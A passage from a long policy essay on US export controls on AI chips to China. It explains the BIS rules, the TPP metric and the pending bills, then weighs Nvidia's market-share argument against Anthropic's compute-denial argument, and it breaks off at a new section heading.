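# Self-interest and security in companies' positions on AI chip export controls

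## What the chip controls restrict and which companies they touch

The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls are government rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The present set dates from October 2022, and American technology companies have taken opposite sides on it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China. It argues that the US is safer if the world, including China, builds AI on American chips and software (the market-share argument). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants none sold to China, arguing that the US is safer if China gets as little advanced computing power as possible (the compute-denial argument).

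Both companies cite national security and have money at stake. Nvidia loses customers when the rules tighten, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the rules hold back. Critics accuse each company of presenting a business interest as a security argument.

### AI chips and how BIS measures them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and both building and using it consist mostly of multiplication and addition. An AI chip performs many of these operations at the same time. Developers connect thousands of chips, first to train a model, which means adjusting its numbers on large amounts of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. The industry calls the processing power for both stages "compute." In June 2025, the AI company xAI had 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer ones in a single fleet, according to *Should the US Sell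 Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report in which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns against such sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of goods and a list of destinations, and an exporter must apply for a licence to send a listed chip to a listed destination. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they will probably be refused, and others under "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open. BIS also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, so its rules cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

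BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips belong on the list. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different formats on one scale. The main threshold for data-centre chips is a TPP of 4,800.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
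|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 16 | 20,800 | 4.3 |

The H200 also scores 15,832 at 16 bits, where its speed halves. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, got this figure by multiplying 989.5 by 16. IFP gives a larger multiple, putting the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, and the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts it at nine. Both appear to use a lower threshold of 1,600, which BIS applies to chips that pack their performance into a small area of silicon. Another tier starts at 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall just below it.

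TPP has known weaknesses. It counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as half of one on 8-bit numbers, but IFP points out that developers cannot yet use the 4-bit format for much of their work. TPP therefore overstates the practical performance of the newest chips. It also leaves out memory. Processing speed tends to limit training, but the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory more often limits inference, and the H20 is much better for inference than its TPP suggests.

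### The rules from October 2022 to mid-2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first of the current controls, which covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and the machines Chinese factories would need to make such chips. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance, and explained that AI models trained on these chips could help design weapons. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives it its powers, for the principle that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, so both sides of the current dispute can find support in the Act.

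The 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by releasing new models with the same performance but slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold, which brought those models under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies based outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Nvidia then developed the H20 chip in response to the new rules.

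On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted destinations. For the first time, it also controlled the weights of some AI models, the numbers that make up a model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date, but companies never had to meet it. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* that on 13 May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and later replace it, and would not enforce it in the meantime.

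The replacement took eighteen months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The Diffusion Rule had moved the older requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, and some exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) advised exporters to check where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters before relying on the non-enforcement policy.

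Controls on sales inside China, by contrast, had loosened after a brief tightening. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there as well, because of the chip's memory and link speeds, and sales stopped. In July the administration changed its mind. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it let them sell in China.

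On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, in return for a 25% payment. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the US on their way to China. Only weeks earlier, Trump had refused to allow sales of a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

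BIS put the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those ceilings leave room for the H200 and, only just, for AMD's MI325X. An applicant must certify that:

- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US, so that 100,000 H200s sold at home would permit up to 50,000 for China;
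- no American order will wait because of the sale, a priority for domestic buyers that the proposed GAIN AI Act would have made law;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised remote users out;
- an independent laboratory in the US will test the chips before they leave.

Oddly, the change meant that a Chinese company could hope for a licence if it wanted H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but would still face a presumption of denial if it wanted them for one in Singapore.

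### The interim final rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent American chips. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese AI developer could train its models on chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in someone else's data centre outside China.

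The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H200s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, far fewer than the leading developers use for training.

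Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because data centres that share their workload over a network count as one. Changing what chips are used for after purchase can also require a licence. Operators that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue the service. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

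The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through smuggling or intermediaries. Companies based in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

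BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and made it harder for chip factories to treat a design from an unvetted customer as uncontrolled. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

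### Bills before Congress

The executive branch made all the rules described so far and can undo them as quickly as it did with the H20. Four bills would extend the controls or limit the executive branch's power to undo them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would allow Congress to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. That month, the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit statutory power over the remote use of controlled chips, a subject BIS has now addressed by regulation. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would address diversion by requiring exported chips to have some means of verifying their location. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill on chipmaking machines, would press allied governments to adopt restrictions as strict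 as US ones and would extend US controls to their companies if they did not.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### The companies and what they stand to gain or lose

A company's business exposure is what it stands to gain or lose from a given control through sales, supply, costs or competition. Five groups of companies matter here, and a control can both help and hurt each of them.

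| Group | How a control can hurt | How a control can help |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD) | They lose Chinese customers, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain a home market without their strongest competitor. | A threshold can admit one company's chip and shut out its rival's. |
| Toolmakers, which make the machines used to manufacture chips (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research) | They lose orders and service contracts from Chinese factories. | A control that binds foreign toolmakers as tightly as American ones stops them from taking the Americans' lost orders. |
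| Memory makers (Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron) | They lose sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. | Limits on chipmaking machines slow Chinese memory makers that might undercut them. |
| Hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | They lose Chinese tenants abroad and must investigate who owns each customer. | They face weaker Chinese cloud companies and less competition for scarce chips. |
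| AI labs, which develop frontier models (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek) | Chinese labs lose compute, and American labs may find their own models under control, as the Diffusion Rule would have had it. | American labs face rivals with less compute and higher costs. |

IFP argues that when supply is tight, H200s for China compete with the newer Blackwell chips for the same memory, packaging and factory capacity. If that is right, sales to China can make American buyers wait longer or pay more, which gives hyperscalers and AI labs a commercial reason to oppose those sales even if they have no Chinese competitors.

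Some companies belong to more than one group. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon is in much the same position. Companies also vary widely in how much revenue they draw from China, so two in the same group may have quite different reasons to care about the controls.

### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

Critics accuse both sides of what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve a company or industry instead of the public. In the classic statement of the idea, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Government can give companies things they cannot get in the market, above all a barrier against new competitors. The gains go to a few companies that will spend heavily to secure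 them, while the cost is spread across many people who barely notice it.

The charge against Anthropic fits this pattern closely, with Chinese labs as the competitors to keep out. The charge against Nvidia differs because Nvidia wants relief from a rule, but an agency that loosens a control to suit a seller is equally captured.

Regulatory capture can occur without bribery when a regulator depends on the industry for knowledge. BIS consults standing committees of industry experts, and it reported in its 2023 rule that it had "engaged extensively" with them in revising the parameters that decide which chips need a licence. One commenter told BIS that there was much about supply chains and technology that the government did not fully understand. That may well be true, but relying on industry for this knowledge also lets regulated companies help set the limits they must follow.

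Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second idea in the article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. Yandle argued that such coalitions are effective and that the partners need not meet or even like each other. The believers supply a reason that a politician can repeat in public, and those who profit supply money and persistence.

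Applying the bootleggers-and-Baptists scheme to chips has two complications. First, each side of the debate has such a coalition, because some people with nothing to sell sincerely believe that American chips in Chinese data centres make the US safer. Second, a single company can be both bootlegger and Baptist, which makes its motive very hard to establish from outside. Even a proven motive would not settle whether the policy is good, since a Sunday closing law may be good or bad for a town whatever the bootleggers earn from it. To show capture, a critic has to show that a company's influence moved the regulator away from the public interest, and that requires some independent view of what the public interest is.

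## The case for selling: keep the world on American chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that the public interest and the company's interest largely coincide. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the US does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He did not argue in detail there for sales to China. The senators mostly asked how smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China, and Huang stressed that national security comes first.

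Two days earlier, Huang had said more in a written statement to two House committees. *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (Curi, 2026) reported that the statement defended letting American companies compete in China within national-security limits. He argued that shutting them out could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese influence. He gave his fullest account in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who played devil's advocate for export controls.

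Officials in the Trump administration make a similar argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, put it as "Winning the AI race = market share", a line that *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticizes. Some senior Republicans disagree. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing on 3 December, said in his opening remarks that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

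The market-share argument has four premises:

1. Developers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, stay with it.
2. Sales abroad pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
3. A home market without Nvidia gives Huawei the scale to cut its costs and improve its chips.
4. American chips abroad carry American influence.

These premises concern what the US gains from selling. To justify selling to China, Huang also has to show that this gain outweighs the harm of giving Chinese AI labs more compute. He conceded to Patel that the sales would give them more, and said "So what?" In his view, China already has enough compute to train dangerous models. Patel's example of such a model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just kept from public release because of its hacking ability. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of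 a kind abundant in China, and that cheap energy lets Chinese labs make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also denied wanting to sell China everything, and said American customers would keep priority for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

### Developers who stay with CUDA

CUDA is the software that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's chips. Developers have accumulated code, tools and habits that depend on it, and a team that moves to another company's chips has to rewrite and retune much of its code. Huang compared CUDA to x86 and Arm, two standards for processor design that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

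Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking customers in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. Huang replied that drivers can switch brands when they buy their next car, but replacing a computing platform takes so much time and effort that most people don't want to do it.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers depend on American chips. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 on American hardware, and immature software makes training on Chinese chips slower and more expensive. But some of this dependence comes from the quality of American chips, which would keep customers only as long as Nvidia stayed ahead. Developers would be locked in only if they stayed even when a rival's chip was as good.

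The largest AI labs seem to be the customers least locked in to one chipmaker. Anthropic, as Patel pointed out, runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work, which is true, but a frontier lab has the engineers to do it. Lock-in is probably much stronger among smaller companies and universities. Their dependence matters for Nvidia's sales, but it gives the US little hold over the Chinese labs that worry supporters of the controls.

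Huang's best reply is that those labs' choice of chips affects everyone who uses their models. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese companies lead in open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. If DeepSeek tunes its next model for Huawei's chips, a bank in Kenya or a ministry in Indonesia that wants to use the model has a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

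### Sales that pay for research

A chip company spends heavily on each new generation before it sells any chips, and the more it sells, the more it can risk on the next design. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in May 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to support such companies. ITIF noted that Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the new restrictions on the H20.

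The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that supports Huang's position, cites Federal Reserve economists' estimates of the cost of export controls since 2010. The affected American companies lost 8.9% of their revenue on average. Their combined stock-market value fell by $158 billion, while the Chinese targets lost $18 billion. These figures cover many products besides AI chips, but they suggest controls can seriously hurt an ordinary supplier.

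Critics can fairly doubt that Nvidia's research depends on Chinese customers, because the company has prospered with almost no revenue from China. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). In the same month investors valued the company at a record $5 trillion. Sales to China later resumed on a small scale, but H200 shipments there brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*).

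Huang answers that the lost market is large. He valued it at $50 billion on an earnings call in May 2025, and he asked Patel to acknowledge that any additional sale benefits the American technology industry. Extra revenue surely doesn't hurt a research budget, but another part of his interview with Patel suggests that a lack of money isn't holding back Nvidia's research. Patel asked why a company with such resources doesn't develop several chip architectures at once. Huang said Nvidia could, but it had no better idea than its current architecture, and the alternatives performed worse in its simulations. He said that with more money, he would invest more in the existing architecture.

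Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and a few memory makers for its supply. When it can sell everything they deliver, a sale to China replaces a sale elsewhere and adds little to revenue, even before the US government takes its 25%.

A defender of the premise could argue that the present boom may not last, and that losing its Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more in a slump. Some of the money Nvidia gives up also goes to Huawei, which spends on research too. The second point seems stronger than any claim about Nvidia's own budget, but it depends on whether Huawei can supply the customers Nvidia loses.

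### Huawei and the value of scale

In his House statement, Huang warned that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. Scale helps a manufacturer partly through the learning curve. As factories make more chips, they waste less material, find faults sooner and get more working chips from each silicon wafer. In many industries, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

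Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling. Cost after *d* doublings is then the starting cost multiplied by 0.8 to the power *d*. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe Huawei's actual output or costs.

| Huawei's cumulative output (illustration) | Doublings | Cost per chip (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 100 |
| 2 million | 1 | 80 |
| 4 million | 2 | 64 |

Suppose that Huawei has made 1 million chips and that Chinese customers want another 3 million. If the US keeps Nvidia out and Huawei fills every order, its cumulative output doubles twice, to 4 million, and its cost falls to 64. If Nvidia wins 2 million of those orders, Huawei's output doubles only once, to 2 million, and its cost falls only to 80, which is 25% higher. Huawei then has less room to undercut American chips in other countries and less profit to spend on its next design.

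This reasoning rests on an unstated assumption that demand, rather than manufacturing capacity, limits Huawei's sales. Suppose instead that Huawei can make only 1 million more chips. Whether or not Nvidia is in the market, Huawei sells all of them and its cost stops falling at 80. Nvidia's 2 million chips then increase the number Chinese buyers get from 1 million to 3 million.

So both the benefit of selling and the harm to security depend on whether Huawei has spare capacity. If it does, an Nvidia sale mostly replaces a Chinese chip, though with a better one. Otherwise, the sale adds the chip's full computing power to China's supply without reducing Huawei's scale. Huang told Patel that Chinese chipmakers have too much capacity and that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. But AI Frontiers cites an estimate of 805,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, well short of Chinese demand.

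Patel thought Huang had contradicted himself, because he seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the only one they have. His answer is consistent, since Chinese labs might prefer Nvidia's chips and still manage with Huawei's. But if Nvidia's chips are better, Chinese labs can do more with them, which is the drawback of selling that Patel was asking about.

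The condition may also be met later even if it isn't met now. Factories take years to build, and companies build them when they expect customers. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a Brookings commentary, argues that a shortage caused by American controls opens opportunities for Huawei and so draws more investment into Chinese chips. On this view, a sale today may weaken the case for Huawei's next factory even if it displaces none of Huawei's current production. The effect would be smaller if the Chinese government paid for the factory regardless. ITIF itself reports that Beijing set up a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, following others in 2014 and 2019.

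Selling Nvidia chips to China could also slow the growth of a rival to Nvidia's CUDA software, even if Huawei makes as many chips as before and sells them all. An engineer at a Chinese lab who can get Nvidia chips has less reason to spend months fixing problems in Huawei's programming tools.

ITIF opposes broad chip bans but supports controls on the machines that make chips, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". These positions partly conflict, because the premise that Nvidia's sales deny Huawei scale is strongest where the machine controls fail. If those controls work, Huawei already cannot expand its production freely, so Nvidia's sales do little to limit its scale.

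The think tanks also had weaker chips in mind. ITIF was defending the H20 in May 2025, seven months before President Trump allowed the far more powerful H200. Brookings favours selling "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips. Neither position sets a fixed limit on chip performance. A chip keeps customers away from Huawei only if it is clearly better than Huawei's own, so each time Huawei improves its chips, the US has a reason to allow stronger ones.

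### Influence and the lesson of 5G

Supporters of the market-share argument often point to 5G, the current generation of mobile phone networks. Huawei sold 5G equipment to operators in much of the world, and American officials worried about the influence this gave Beijing. Huang told the House committees in December that the US must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G" by ceding leadership in AI infrastructure to China.

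Officials and Huang differ on what the mistake was. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that countries bought from Huawei because the US failed to put together packages it could export. Huang told Patel that American policy had driven the US telecommunications industry out of most of the world. Kratsios's version supports making better offers to other countries but, unlike Huang's, has little bearing on restrictions on selling to China.

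The comparison has a more basic problem, according to AI Frontiers. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, but an AI chip can run almost any model, and its maker doesn't control which. American chips already run Chinese models around the world. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many of its users are Western companies with American chips. Patel similarly saw no reason why using a Chinese model should lead to using Chinese hardware, since DeepSeek's open models can run on any company's chips.

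Huang replied that a model may run on a chip but run badly. Engineers tune a model for particular hardware, and retuning it for other chips takes skilled work. American labs can do that work, but buyers in the Middle East or the global south may choose whatever performs best "out of the box". Part of the comparison still holds, because even a modest difference in convenience could sway many purchases, especially if the seller also offers finance and support.

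This restores only part of the case for selling, though. If models move easily between chips, it matters little to the US whether DeepSeek tunes a model for Huawei's chips or Nvidia's. If moving them is hard, keeping Chinese developers on CUDA helps Nvidia sell hardware elsewhere, but it still gives Washington no control over what the models do. When Patel asked how an American technology stack would stop a more capable Chinese lab from launching cyberattacks, Huang answered, "There's no guarantee either way."

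Even in a contest over hardware, the 5G comparison holds only if Huawei has chips worth exporting. Patel doubted that it would, arguing that controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories at the 7-nanometre generation while Nvidia moves to much finer ones. Huang responded that manufacturing explains only a small part of recent progress. He estimated that transistors improved by about 75% between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, while the chips as a whole became 50 times better. He attributed most of that gain to design and software, skills that Chinese engineers also have.

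Brookings argues that Huawei could also gain influence through its devices. The company has sold huge numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and future AI systems will divide their work between such devices and data centres. A country with many Huawei devices may find an all-Huawei system attractive if American chips are only slightly better. This is a plausible reason to compete hard in those regions, even if the US sold nothing to China.

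### The American AI exports programme

The Trump administration adopted the argument about influence as policy in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan called for exporting the American AI stack as a package of US chips, the software that runs on them, cloud services and AI models. Executive Order 14320 set up a programme to do this. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, later gave the reason in a post on X. He wrote that China was exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models, and that the US would lose large parts of the world unless it made the American stack just as easy to buy. AI Frontiers disputed the claim about Huawei in December 2025, saying that the company was not yet exporting AI chips.

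The programme took more than a year to produce a list of packages. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 consortia, groups of companies that sell together, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM. The official name is the American SI Exports Program because the government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The department is also setting up a National SI Center to act as the main gateway for these exports (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026).

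Each consortium had to offer every layer: hardware, data handling, models, security and applications. The Salesforce-led consortium, for example, combines Salesforce's cloud service, models from Salesforce and other companies, and software agents for office work. American diplomats present the packages to foreign governments as options to choose from. Packages that buyers choose get faster export-control reviews, help from US officials in dealing with the foreign government, and priority referrals for federal financing.

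On 30 November the department relaxed the requirement to sell a full package by opening a second phase, in which companies can apply for support for a single deal without covering every layer. This may help smaller suppliers, but it also weakens the requirement meant to bring American models along with American chips. Meanwhile, the government had pursued very large chip deals directly. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), an agreement from the same month allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced semiconductors to Qatar.

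Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order, warned in 2025 that the US might help to build data centres abroad, even with public money, and then find them running Chinese models. He proposed that American AI developers help build the data centres and run their own services in them. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) raises a different concern, that the government will approve deals the industry would have made anyway. The programme is too new for its results to show whether either concern is justified.

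### From packages abroad to chips in China

The exports programme gives only limited support to Nvidia's case for selling to China. A full package brings influence through American models, cloud services and support, which the supplier can update or withdraw. An H200 sold on its own to a Chinese data centre comes with none of these. Chinese labs will use it to train and run their own models, and the US loses most of its control once the chip arrives. Krishnan drew this distinction when discussing the 2025 restrictions on the H20, citing "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to American chips physically inside China. The administration he advises still approved sales of the H200 to China that December.

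A longer argument does connect the two policies. If Nvidia sells chips to Chinese labs, the labs keep writing for CUDA, their open models run best on Nvidia hardware, and customers in other countries buy that hardware to run them. Each step is credible, though there is little evidence for the last two. Even if every step holds, selling to China would spread American chips running Chinese models, while the exports programme is meant to spread American models too.

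Huang replies that AI is a cake of five layers, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and that the US must win in all of them. He asked Patel why chipmakers should have to give up the whole Chinese market for the sake of a different layer. That is a fair question for an AI lab that favours controls, but it applies equally to Nvidia, because selling chips to Chinese labs strengthens the chip layer and gives American model developers stronger competitors.

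## The case for denial: computing power is the scarce input

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, so he doesn't treat chip sales as one industry's revenue to weigh against another's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls chips and chipmaking tools the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. By powerful AI he means systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run in such numbers that together they form "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

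Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, put the case most bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, days after BIS turned the H200 decision into regulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he added that it was like making that sale and then bragging that Boeing had made the casings. He was mocking the market-share argument, since an American brand on the parts is no comfort if the buyer gets the weapon. But the comparison assumes that selling the chips is like selling weapons, which is the point in dispute. Unlike warheads, which have no civilian use, most chips do ordinary commercial work, and their military value depends on what Chinese labs build with them.

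The full compute-denial argument tries to fill that gap with four premises:

1. AI capability grows with compute.
2. China matches the US in talent and data, but not in chips.
3. The next few years matter most.
4. AI has military and intelligence uses.

Some people with no AI model to sell hold much the same view, including Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations and David Feith at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

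### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's demands have grown since January 2025. That month Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked the government to ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell freely, and to close loopholes quickly enough to keep China from getting millions of chips. In April the company supported the AI Diffusion Rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

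Anthropic's summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), lists three changes the company wanted to the rule. Countries in the middle tier could get more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements with Washington. The amount those countries could buy without a licence (then about 1,700 H100s, or $40 million worth) would fall, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit. BIS would get more money for enforcement. The administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

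Anthropic gives the fullest statement of this case in *2028*, a paper published in May 2026. It calls for tighter controls on smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and on chipmaking machines. It also wants the government to act against distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. BIS has since met part of the demand on foreign data centres through its 31 May guidance on chip sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad and its 19 November rule on rented computing power. Anthropic also supports exporting American AI to the rest of the world, so it disagrees with Nvidia mainly about China.

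In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. He called the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH bills a good first step.

### Why better algorithms do not replace chips

The first premise rests on scaling laws, the regular improvement that developers see when they train models with more compute and data. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each 20-point gain costs ten times as much as the one before, so frontier labs need far more chips every year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the compute for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

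In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek seemed to have found a way around the need for large amounts of computing power. It reported training a model close to the American frontier for about $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% after DeepSeek released a second model built on the first. If good engineering could replace chips, the controls would achieve little.

Amodei answered that the $6 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, perhaps a half to a third as many as a major American lab. He also thought the low cost was normal, because he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model was also somewhat worse than the American ones, which would roughly halve the expected cost again, so it could have cost an eighth as much as a year-old American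 model without breaking the trend.

His more important point is that labs put the savings into better models. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency, so that the 40% score costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Better models are so valuable that a lab still spends the full $10 million and gets a higher score. Efficiency gains therefore multiply a lab's effective compute. If both countries adopt the same method, a country with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute.

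To close a tenfold gap this way, China would need methods ten times as efficient as those of American labs. Amodei says single improvements of that size are only occasional, and he expected American labs to adopt DeepSeek's improvements quickly. Finding new methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

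Barath Harithas is less certain that this will last. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he points out that today's models need so much compute partly because researchers designed them around the chips they had. He expects China to look for algorithms that need much less. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, though American labs could probably use it too, and on more chips.

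A more definite limit of Amodei's reasoning is that it applies to the frontier and not to any fixed level of capability. As methods improve, a lab needs fewer chips to match a given model, such as one that can hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Controls can therefore delay China in reaching that level but can't prevent it. To that extent, Huang has a point when he says that China has enough compute for dangerous models.

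### Running models takes chips too

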